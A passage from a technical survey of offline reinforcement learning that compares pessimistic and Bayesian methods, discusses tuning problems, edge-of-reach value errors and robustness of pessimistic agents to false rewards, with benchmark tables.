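Their example has 1,000 arms. The best arm gives a reward 99 per cent of the time and has 10,000 samples, while the others give one 1 per cent of the time and have one sample each. At least one of the others will almost certainly have a perfect average from its single sample, so the greedy rule picks a bad arm. If the reward rates were reversed, LCB would choose the well-sampled bad arm and lose 0.98 in expected reward. The sample counts are the same in both versions, so the data alone don't favour pessimism.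 The reason to favour it is the belief that neglected options are usually bad, which a Bayesian would put into the prior.

The experiments mostly support the argument. On a grid of 64 squares, a method that penalised uncertainty did best over a wide range of datasets. On four simple video games, with 500,000 recorded steps each, an unpenalised learner did well on highly random data and badly on data from a near-optimal player. A pessimistic learner imitated the near-optimal player and improved somewhat on more varied data. But in one game, Freeway, the pessimistic learner barely beat imitation, while the unpenalised learner was near-optimal on data of intermediate randomness.

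The pessimistic learner in the games penalised distance from the recorded behaviour, because Buckman and colleagues had no usable uncertainty estimate for neural networks. Like conservative Q-learning with a fixed α, such a learner may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. The failure in Freeway may therefore be better evidence about this kind of penalty than about pessimism in general.

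### Planning for many possible worlds

The Bayesian approach extends to problems with many steps. Let J(π, m) be the return of policy π in a model m of the environment. Ni and colleagues contrast two objectives:

pessimistic: max over π of ( min over plausible m of J(π, m) )

Bayesian: max over π of E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn from the posterior

A policy trained on the Bayesian objective can learn after deployment. The agent doesn't know which model is the real one, but the rewards and states it observes are evidence, so the best policy depends on its full history. In a bandit, the arm with the highest posterior mean is the right choice only when the agent can't use the results in later choices.

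Ni and colleagues demonstrate this on a bandit with two arms and 100 steps. The first arm gives one unit of reward half the time, and the dataset contains nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always picks the first arm. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm briefly and then keeps whichever looks better. With ten tries of the second arm, it loses about 3 units out of an expected 50 if that arm gives a reward only 20 per cent of the time, and gains about 30 if the arm does so 80 per cent of the time.

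Their algorithm for larger problems, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and treats them as equally probable. Each simulated episode uses one of the 100 from start to finish, and the policy has a memory of the episode so far. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that also learns a model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL simulated robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
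| NeoRL simulated robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was behind on average in all four groups, though not by much on the D4RL robots. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. This fits the bandit theory, in which pessimism helps most when the data concentrate on good behaviour.

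Adding a penalty to NEUBAY's rewards gives a cleaner comparison because nothing else changes. On the D4RL robot tasks, a small penalty made no real difference (80.4 against 80.1), and a penalty 25 times as large cut the average to 57.4. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 12 or less. But with data from a half-trained Hopper policy, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

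NEUBAY has no penalty, but its threshold for ending simulated episodes depends on an estimate of uncertainty. By default, the threshold is the largest disagreement between its models in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered it to the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Episodes became too short, and the estimated values rose far above the real returns.

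Learning after deployment accounts for only part of the results. An agent without memory scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots, against 80.1 with memory, and did slightly better than NEUBAY on NeoRL. In AntMaze, however, removing the memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

Ni and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach for datasets with low quality or moderate coverage, when the agent may adapt after deployment. For safety-critical uses, they suggest restoring the penalty on unfamiliar states. In the hospital, a Bayesian agent might give an untried drug to a few patients because the results would help it treat later ones. On average that could save lives, but the first patients would bear the risk.

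## How much pessimism is right, and how is it set?

Every pessimistic method requires someone to choose at least one number before training. This is the disagreement threshold in methods with a halt state, the penalty weight λ in MOPO, and the strength α in conservative Q-learning (CQL). Methods that train inside a learned model also need a length for their simulated episodes, or rollouts. The theorems supply values for some of these numbers, but with constants so large that a program using them would hardly depart from the recorded behaviour. In practice people try several values and keep the best one, but the way they determine which is best is a problem.

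### Too little and too much

In the single-decision example used earlier to explain CQL, the rare action makes up 10 per cent of the record and has an estimated value of 12, against 10 for the common action. CQL takes the rare action with probability 0.1 + 0.09/α, up to a limit of 1. The estimate of 12 may be right, or a few lucky samples may have pushed it up from a true value of 8.

| α | Probability of the rare action | Return if it is really worth 12 | Return if it is really worth 8 |
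|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

The smallest α is the best choice if the estimate is right and the worst if it is wrong. With the largest α, the agent gets the same return as it would by copying the behaviour policy. The recorded data are the same in both columns, so they aren't enough to choose α.

The other settings cause similar problems. If the detector's threshold is too high, the planner treats badly modelled pairs as known and exploits the errors. If it is too low, the planner avoids actions that people actually took. A small λ lets estimated values climb far above the real returns until the policy collapses, and a large λ leaves only paths on which the models agree almost perfectly, mostly the recorded ones. Rollout length is harder to classify as more or less pessimistic. Model errors build up over long rollouts, but short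 rollouts cause a separate problem that researchers overlooked for years.

Adding pessimism until overestimates disappear may not produce the best policy. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) reports that on a simulated puzzle task, stronger pessimism kept reducing overestimation, but the policy eventually got worse.

### Most published settings came from the environment

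Researchers usually train a policy with each of many settings, run all the policies in the simulator and report the best. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most offline papers do this, and gives CQL as an example. CQL's developers built it on algorithms that others had already tuned in the same environments, then chose the step size by running the learned policies there. In a hospital, this procedure would mean treating patients with dozens of untested policies to find a safe one.

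Jackson and colleagues sort the practices into four kinds:

- train one policy and deploy it unchanged;
- train several and choose among them with trial runs before deployment;
- train several and choose among them during deployment;
- train one and keep training it on new data.

Many papers claim to do the first kind but do the second, and don't report how many trials they used. Their scores therefore reflect how much tuning each group did as well as how good its algorithm is. Methods that learn a model have often had a further advantage, because their code contained the environment's own rule for when an episode ends, for instance when a robot has fallen over. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule so that their results would be comparable, but they call it unrealistic.

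Their protocol measures how many trial episodes tuning takes. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, pick eight, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them by running one episode at a time. They repeat the choice 500 times and record how well the chosen policy performs after each number of episodes.

More trials did not always help. On half-trained Hopper data, ReBRAC produced a cluster of policies with a lower average return than the reliable ones but a higher best return. While the bandit was trying each policy for the first time, it became more likely to prefer one of these erratic policies, since a single good episode is weak evidence of a policy's average return. This problem does not appear when a paper treats each policy's true average return as known.

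The model-based methods did poorly under this protocol. On datasets outside simulated running and walking, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth of ten algorithms and never beat plain imitation, however many trial runs they got. Their designers had tested them only on the running and walking robots. Part of the problem was how these methods train their policies, because a version that kept MOPO's model but trained the policy with ReBRAC beat all three on six of nine datasets.

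The score of a single algorithm on a single dataset can also vary widely between papers. On Hopper data collected by a half-trained policy, one version of the CQL paper gives CQL 58.0, while the MOReL paper gives it 86.6 and cites the CQL paper as its source. MOReL itself scored 95.4, so its lead is either 9 points or 37. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list CQL at 61.9 on a newer release of the data. MOPO rose from 28.0 in the MOReL paper to 62.8 in the 2024 table. Changes to the datasets explain some of this variation, and settings and code presumably explain much of the rest. A ten-point difference between two methods in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

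### Choosing from the log alone

Someone who has only logged data must estimate how good each candidate policy is without running it. This raises the original difficulty again, because the candidates worth having are those that depart from the logged behavior.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that offline algorithms are not robust to their settings, but that one can rank the resulting policies reliably with a suitable algorithm and way of estimating Q-values. A common way to rank policies is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a new Q-network to estimate the value of one fixed policy from the log, but that network has settings too. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation". Their selection method has no settings and worked on Atari games. With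 continuous actions, poor Q-functions degraded its choices, so they combined it with ordinary policy evaluation.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses a simpler method. It trains controllers that hold buses at stops, using records of buses that ran without such control, and rates each setting by the average value that the controller's own Q-network assigns at the end of training. This number clearly separated the good controllers from the bad ones. But using it to choose the amount of pessimism would be risky, because lowering the penalty raises the estimated values whether or not the policy improves. Picking the setting with the highest value would therefore tend to select the least pessimistic one.

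*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that nobody can realistically tune in advance how closely a policy should follow the recorded behaviour, because doing so requires knowing when the evaluation method becomes unreliable. It instead lets the user adjust the closeness while the policy runs. That seems sensible where a person is watching and can undo a bad adjustment in time.

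Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) make the most complete attempt so far in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train an ensemble of models on the logged data and adjust the models' settings until the ensemble's prediction error roughly matches the disagreement among its members. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the ensemble is overconfident and its predictions can't be trusted. They then run each candidate policy in the models and keep the one with the highest median return.

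They tested this as a way to tune IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL. On 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the predicted returns had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5 with the real ones. On the ten tasks that allowed comparison with older evaluation methods, their method met that standard on six and fitted Q-evaluation met it on four. The bandit method, which tunes by trial runs, needed about 5,000 steps of real interaction to find equally good settings for ReBRAC on one robot-hand task and 36,000 on Hopper. On Walker2d it did not find equally good settings within the budget.

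So the method failed to meet the standard on 10 of 28 tasks, which is a lot if a failure means deploying a bad policy. The results also come mostly from single training runs, because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too many resources. A second algorithm from the same group predicts a policy's actual return. Its average error on Hopper was 70, compared with 550 for fitted Q-evaluation, and its predictions tended to be too low when data were scarce. However, Fellows and colleagues collected those datasets themselves to give broad coverage, and a typical log has narrower coverage.

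When some live use is allowed, the level of pessimism can be chosen during deployment. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains candidates with different algorithms and settings, predicts how well each would do after further training, and deploys the one with the highest upper confidence bound. If later results lower that bound below another candidate's, it switches to that candidate. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a pool of five policies and chooses among them by state. It often develops a strong preference for one, but it used more than one in all 12 test settings. This is the same optimism that exploring agents use, applied to a few policies that a cautious method may already have vetted.

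### When a perfect model made things worse

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method at the time, with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. The average score on Walker2d fell from 98 to 8. This is unexpected if the penalties in MOPO and its successors serve their intended purpose of guarding against errors in the learned model, because a better model should then help and a perfect one should make the penalties unnecessary.

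A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero everywhere. The result therefore holds for any method whose pessimism consists of a penalty on model uncertainty, since all such methods are the same program without that penalty. That program is ordinary reinforcement learning in a correct simulator, except that the simulated episodes start from recorded states and stop after a few steps.

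Suppose an agent is in a row of rooms numbered from 0 and can move one room or stay at each step. Staying in room 1 earns a reward of 1 per step, and nothing else earns a reward. The dataset covers rooms 0 to 2, rollouts last three steps, and γ is 0.9. A rollout from room 2 can reach room 5 only on its last step, so room 5 appears in the training data as a next state s′ but never as a state s. Bellman backups therefore keep using its value without ever correcting it.

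Suppose the network's initial guess for the value of room 5 is 20. Room 4 is then worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, room 3 is worth 16.2, and walking from room 1 to room 5 is worth 13.1. Staying in room 1 is worth 10, so the agent walks towards an empty room, even though its model of the building is perfect. The overestimate can then grow, because a neural network shares its weights across states. Raising the value of room 4 tends to raise room 5 as well, so the next round of updates starts from a higher number.

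Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach, meaning that rollouts can reach them on the last step but never earlier, whatever the policy. They describe updates that use these states' values as "bootstrapping from the void". Unrecorded actions cause the same failure in ordinary offline Q-learning.

Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. On the benchmark, model errors could have caused the runaway Q-values only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million a step, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10. In a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics, the policy improved at first, then began to head for the edge, and finally ignored the rewards. The problem disappeared when Sims and colleagues used the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

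The penalties worked because model uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states also lie far from the data, so penalizing uncertainty happens to discourage the policy from visiting them. This is a fragile coincidence to depend on, because if someone tunes λ and later improves the model, the penalty shrinks and the policy could collapse.

The proposed fix, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the model penalty and makes the value estimates pessimistic instead. It trains an ensemble of Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates differ most for states whose values are never updated during training, so taking the minimum lowers the value most for those states, where pessimism is needed. The table gives average D4RL scores over three datasets for each robot.

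| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Existing methods' performance on HalfCheetah hardly dropped with true dynamics, so the claim that they "completely fail" is too strong for that robot. With learned models, RAVL scored slightly below MOBILE over 12 datasets (77.3 against 80.0) but needed about 70 per cent less computing time.

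RAVL is still pessimistic, but it is less restrictive than taking the minimum over Q-networks without a model. When the Q-networks train only on recorded steps, the minimum penalises any action that departs from the behaviour policy. RAVL trains them on model rollouts, which include the learned policy's own actions, so the minimum penalises only states at the edge of what the rollouts reach. On HalfCheetah data from a half-trained policy, RAVL scored 78.7, against 65.9 for EDAC, its model-free counterpart.

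Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the edge effect dominates on these benchmarks because the learned models are very accurate. In a hospital, where a model of patients would be poor, model error and the edge effect would occur together, and a penalty on model error might help. Longer rollouts are another remedy. When Ni and colleagues shortened theirs, the estimated values rose sharply, which fits the edge-of-reach account.

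### When offline learning is worth the trouble

Plain imitation needs no penalty weight and has far fewer ways to go wrong. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, ask when the extra machinery pays, even if the imitator gets expert data. ("Behavioral cloning" is the field's name for plain imitation.)

Their theory covers tasks in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1, such as succeeding or failing once. With S states, an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, N samples and the coverage coefficient C*, the two losses are at most about

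imitation: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

conservative offline learning: √( C* · S · H/N ) + C* · S · H/N

apart from constants and logarithms. Take 100 states, 100 steps and a million samples. If the data come from a perfect expert, C* is 1, and the bounds are 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for offline learning. If C* is 1.01, imitation's bound jumps to 0.51 and the other stays at 0.11. The horizon multiplies every small departure from the expert, and C* rises above 1 easily. It does so if the expert is sometimes careless, or if the agent starts from different places than the expert did.

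These are upper bounds, so comparing them only compares guarantees. Experiments on small grids were consistent with the bounds, though, with imitation doing best on data that matched the expert exactly and offline learning doing much better once the starting positions changed.

The advantage of learning from rewards over imitating an expert also depends on the layout of the task. In most states of a typical navigation problem, many actions are fine, and the exact choice matters only in a few places, such as a narrow doorway. An agent that uses rewards can learn which actions are good enough in the open, while an imitator has to copy the expert's choices even where they are arbitrary. This advantage disappears along a cliff edge, where every step matters.

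On three simulated robot-arm tasks, Kumar and colleagues compared success rates in per cent, with equal amounts of data in every column.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned offline, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

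In the last column, CQL did far better with noisy data from a scripted expert that sometimes made mistakes than with clean demonstrations. The noisy data contain information about how to recover from errors, which flawless demonstrations lack.

The second column shows that untuned CQL was no better than imitation overall. It did better only after the researchers adjusted it, based on how the Q-values behaved during training and not on trial runs. If the values became extremely negative, for example, they randomly switched off parts of the Q-network to stop it from overfitting. They don't present this as a full solution to tuning. The gains were smaller on four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations. Tuned CQL did better than imitation on one, worse on one and the same on one, and both methods scored zero on the last.

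Offline reinforcement learning therefore looks worthwhile when episodes are long, the data are of mixed quality, good behaviour must be pieced together from different episodes, and somebody can tune the method. When the log is fairly small, its decisions are consistently good, and there is no way to check settings, imitation is likely to work better.

### Looser pessimism and newer benchmarks

Much recent work tries to make results depend less on the amount of pessimism. Kim and Oh's multi-step version of CQL tolerates a wide range of α. It also avoided the initial drop in performance that agents trained offline often show when they start learning online. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a pessimism weight of 1 in every environment. Their method computes its updates from actions that are near the learned policy's own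 but have a higher lower confidence bound. It shrinks the permitted distance to zero over training, on the reasoning that a better policy needs less protection.

Scores on D4RL's robot tasks are now so close together that they distinguish methods poorly, and many groups have moved to *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). It was built for agents that must reach any goal they are given, and has 85 datasets in eight types of environment. Some of its tasks require joining pieces of different episodes, planning far ahead or handling randomness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how researchers adapt it to ordinary offline learning. They fix one goal, relabel the recorded steps with rewards for reaching it, and repeat this for five goals in each environment.

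Having five related tasks allows more honest tuning. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* marks one task in each domain for tuning and reports results on all of them. On one task, in which an ant navigates a maze from images, IQL from 2021 and the paper's new method both scored 78, while ReBRAC scored 54. This is only one task, but it reverses the order of IQL and ReBRAC on D4RL's mazes. How methods rank on one benchmark is poor evidence of how they will rank on another.

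Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, question whether the debate should be about the amount of pessimism. They test a robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is then tested on all the others. The correct movements are the same from every position, only rotated.

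They prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network can generalise perfectly however low the pessimistic values are, as long as the values are equally low in matching states and the best action stays far enough ahead of the rest. They also prove that mild pessimism that is uneven across matching states can generalise worse than extreme pessimism. With ordinary networks on the robot arm, performance stayed close to optimal when pessimism was applied evenly, at ten times the largest possible return. Uneven pessimism never did better than even pessimism, and it did worse as its level rose.

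A fixed dataset usually makes pessimism uneven. If most episodes start with the arm's shoulder on the left, a penalty for scarce data falls mainly on states with the shoulder on the right, and the agent learns different behaviour for the same problem. With both IQL and CQL, Weltevrede and colleagues got better generalisation by training the policy to act alike in a state and its rotated copy, without changing the value estimates, than by adding rotated copies to the data.

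## Why can pessimistic agents behave well under a wrong reward?

Pessimistic offline agents often behave well even when they learn from false rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with a false one, and in many cases the resulting agents still did better than the policy that had produced the data. This is surprising because pessimistic methods steer agents away from states that the data don't cover but treat the recorded rewards as correct, and agents that learn by trial and error usually behave badly when their rewards are false.

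The false rewards were either zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward gives the strangest result on Hopper. Hopper's true reward is 1 for each step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. With the sign reversed, staying upright loses points, so the agent would score best by falling over at once.

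Li and colleagues used data from a half-trained policy whose episodes lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. They trained an agent on this data with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm. It evaluates a policy with whichever Q-function makes the policy look worst relative to the recorded actions, choosing only from Q-functions that roughly fit the data. With the reversed reward, the agent stayed up for 998 steps on average. It scored 91.5 on the D4RL scale, compared with 44.3 for the half-trained policy and 84.8 for ATAC with the true reward.

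### A constraint that nobody wrote down

The explanation is that pessimism adds a hidden constraint to the problem. Write r̃ for the reward in the dataset, whether it is right or wrong. Let c(s, a) be 0 for state-action pairs inside the data's support, meaning the pairs that the data-collecting process can produce, and 1 for all others. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

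maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here V_r̃(π) and V_c(π) are the expected discounted totals of r̃ and c under policy π. Since c is never negative, the constraint limits the agent to policies that never leave the support of the data, and the agent maximises the given reward among these. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The name is a metaphor, since the tendency comes entirely from the low values that the algorithm gives to anything outside the data.

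The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm guards against the worst case outside the data. Its policy does well under every reward function that agrees with r̃ on the recorded state-action pairs, including functions with very low rewards elsewhere. One such function is r̃ − λc, which subtracts λ at every step outside the data. If λ is large, a policy that does well under this function rarely leaves the data.

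The penalty λ needed to keep an agent in familiar states depends on the length of the task. In a deterministic problem with H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy that stays in familiar states earns at least −H, and one that leaves them earns at most H − λ. Any λ above 2H therefore makes leaving the worse choice, whatever rewards the data contain. With a smaller penalty, the agent may leave, or accept a small risk of leaving by chance, as MOReL's planner did in the room example.

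Li and colleagues show that nine algorithms have this property when their pessimism is strong enough. The nine include MOReL, VI-LCB and a version of MOPO with a large penalty, but not conservative Q-learning (CQL) or implicit Q-learning (IQL). The proofs cover problems whose states can be listed in a table, and they assume the best policy can be found, which can be hard with neural networks.

### The lava and the key

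A five-by-five grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent starts in a corner and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Reaching a key gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives −1, and any other move gives −0.01. An agent that reaches the key stays there until the episode ends at step 20.

The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the shortest safe route to the key. In the other 400 it walks into the lava, and the recording stops there.

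An imitator that copies the most common action in each state follows the 400 into the lava, for an average return of −1.19. Every action it copies is in the data, but the last one leads to a state where the data contain no actions. An agent that picks familiar actions one step at a time can still end up in an unfamiliar state, so it has to look ahead to avoid this.

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) looks ahead. It earned 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and with all three false ones. To see why, suppose that every reward is zero and the penalty for a state-action pair with n samples is 1/√n. Each of the 20 steps on the route to the key has at least 100 samples, so its penalty is at most 0.1, and the whole route is worth at least −2.

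Now suppose the lava comes on the fifth move. The lava state has no recorded actions, so PEVI assigns it a floor value, which Li and colleagues set below any value a recorded path could reach. Here that is −16, the maximum penalty of 1 for each of the 15 remaining steps, plus 1 more. The reversed reward gives 1 for touching the lava, which is too little to make up for the floor. The route to the lava is therefore worth about −16, and PEVI goes to the key.

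The low floor is essential. In the original version of PEVI, values can't fall below zero, so if all the rewards were zero, both routes would have a value of 0 and the algorithm wouldn't favor the key. The 1/√n penalty isn't needed in this grid, because every action has a fixed outcome.

### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data helps only if the data mostly show good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. To measure it, they take a class of possible rewards and find the policies that solve the constrained problem for each one. If the largest shortfall of any of these policies from the best true return is ε, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε.

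More varied data can raise a pessimistic agent's return under the correct reward but lower it under a wrong one. Suppose that a dataset supports three ways of staying inside, with true returns of 95, 92 and 90, and that 95 is the best return possible. Even the most misleading reward lowers the agent's return by only 5, so the bias is 1/5. Suppose instead that another route would return 100, and that someone adds data supporting both that route and one that returns 20. With the correct reward, the agent now gets 100 instead of 95, but with a wrong reward it may get only 20, and the bias falls to 1/80.

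Data from a perfect expert have an infinite positive bias, because an agent can stay within them only by acting perfectly. Non-expert data can have a similar effect if they have a length bias, meaning that longer recorded episodes are better ones. In Hopper, a fall ends the episode, and in the data from a half-trained agent the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. The lava data also have a length bias, although four-fifths of the episodes are failures.

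Length bias is common because people interrupt failures. Li and colleagues point out on their project page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that researchers with limited time often stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress, and that they step in before it can do damage.

An episode can also end because something good happened, and then the same mechanism works against the agent's purpose. A hospital chart ends when the patient dies or goes home. If the data stop in both cases, a pessimistic agent with a poor reward would favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. Someone has to mark going home as a state that lasts forever, so that it counts as staying inside the data.

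When Li and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d with false rewards, they deleted the recorded steps in which the robot fell, because otherwise lying on the ground would have counted as a recorded state in which the agent could remain. In their robot-arm tasks, they marked success as permanent. They never gave the agents a correct reward, but the datasets still contained some information about which endings were good.

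### The results across 30 datasets

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms: ATAC, CQL, IQL, PSPI (a practical form of Bellman-consistent pessimism), and the decision transformer, a network that predicts the recorded action given a target return and has no explicit pessimism. They ran each algorithm on 15 D4RL datasets for simulated robots and on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, including those used to choose settings and those for a separate safety test. The table gives ATAC's average D4RL scores over ten random seeds. "Replay" data are the full record of an agent's training up to the half-trained level.

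| Data | Behaviour policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
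| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper with the true reward, ATAC did better on the replay data, which include many kinds of behaviour, than on data from a half-trained agent. With the reversed reward, it did about half as well on the replay data as on the half-trained agent's data, because the replay data contained more ways of staying upright, some of them poor.

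HalfCheetah never falls, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so its data have no length bias. On the half-trained data, the agents with false rewards did about as well as plain imitation. On the mixture of half-trained and expert data, the agent with the reversed reward scored 41.0, about the level of the half-trained policy, although the data also included expert running. This is the result expected from the constrained problem, since the agent stayed inside the data and chose the worst behaviour it could find there.

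With false rewards on the half-trained Walker2d data, CQL scored between 1 and 15, while the behaviour policy scored 62. The false rewards probably didn't cause these low scores. When Li and colleagues gave CQL the true reward but deleted the falls, its score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, while ATAC's barely changed (86.8 to 86.4). They suspect that CQL's training becomes less stable when no episode has a marked end. On expert data for Walker2d, CQL scored 108 with every kind of reward.

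The results look more useful than they are because the researchers tuned the degree of pessimism by true score in the simulator, as most offline papers do, separately for each dataset and kind of reward. With the reversed reward, one of the two most pessimistic of ATAC's four settings scored best on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 8 with the true reward. A worse reward seems to need more pessimism, which fits the theory, but someone who has only a wrong reward can't tune this way. The tuning was also noisy. With random rewards on one Hopper dataset, PSPI averaged 101 in the two tuning runs and 59 in the ten final runs.

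Each Meta-World task came with 110 recorded episodes, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added. The agents then had to reach 50 new goals. The reversed reward is never negative, so a failed attempt that lasts the full 500 steps usually earns more than a quick success. But the data for a failed attempt stop at 500 steps, while a success leads to a state that lasts forever, so the agent can stay within the data only by succeeding.

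With false rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or outperformed imitation. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58 per cent of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82 per cent, and ATAC with the reversed reward 92 per cent. On a bin-picking task, imitation succeeded 72 per cent of the time and ATAC about 40 per cent with either reward, which suggests a weakness in the algorithm rather than an effect of the reward. Li and colleagues note that the original Meta-World data, which have no marked endings, generally lack a positive bias because every episode has the same length.

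### Safe data and safe agents

The same theory implies that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be safe. The half-trained Hopper policy often fell, but the dataset was safe once the researchers deleted the falls.

Deleting the unsafe states from a dataset makes it cover only safe ones, but this may remove every safe policy from the data. Suppose every recorded path across a room passes through a hazard. Deleting the hazardous steps leaves no complete recorded path across the room. An agent that has to cross must then go outside the data, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

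For tasks without a fixed length, the guarantee limits a discounted average of the probability that the agent has already left the data, so, like MOReL's bound, it gives little weight to late failures. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, it limits the probability that the agent ever leaves the data.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 16 datasets from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark that assigns simulated robots a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with the true rewards. For comparison, they used the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task, which was trained on all the data and given a target for the total cost. Agents counted as safe if their cost stayed below a set limit. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6 and the best specialised algorithm on 7.

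ATAC with a simple data filter worked about as well as methods designed for safety, though none of them was reliably safe. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit, compared with 0.7 to 2.5 times for the specialised algorithms. Li and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour is hard to learn from those datasets. The filter may also have removed the paths needed to learn a safe policy. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the averages come from only three seeds.

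### When the data are biased the wrong way

The data can also make a pessimistic agent behave badly under a correct reward. The agent avoids treatments that are rare in the data, even good ones, so if doctors gave a good drug to younger patients but rarely to those over 80, the agent will keep withholding it from the older group. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents can pick up social biases in this way, including racial and gender biases, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct them.

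A pessimistic agent may learn to avoid harm without any examples of harm. For example, a hospital wouldn't have to injure patients to teach a program what not to do, as long as its records contain enough good treatment for the program to follow from start to finish.

Some later work found much less robustness. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) argue that a pessimistic agent trained on fully reversed rewards learns nearly the worst policy that the data support. On Hopper data from a mix of half-trained and expert policies, reversing the rewards cut TD3+BC's score from 105.9 to 16.9. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all five algorithms scored between 88 and 96 on this kind of data with reversed rewards.

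The two theories agree, since the solution to the constrained problem under a reversed reward is the worst policy that stays inside the data. They differ on how bad that policy is, and the treatment of falls may explain why. If the data include the falls, an agent can fall over without leaving the data, and that is the best thing to do under a reversed reward. This would also explain why CQL with reversed rewards scored 67.7 on half-trained Walker2d data in the tests of Xu and colleagues but only 14.5 in those of Li and colleagues, since deleting the falls seemed to break CQL. The algorithms and tuning also differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

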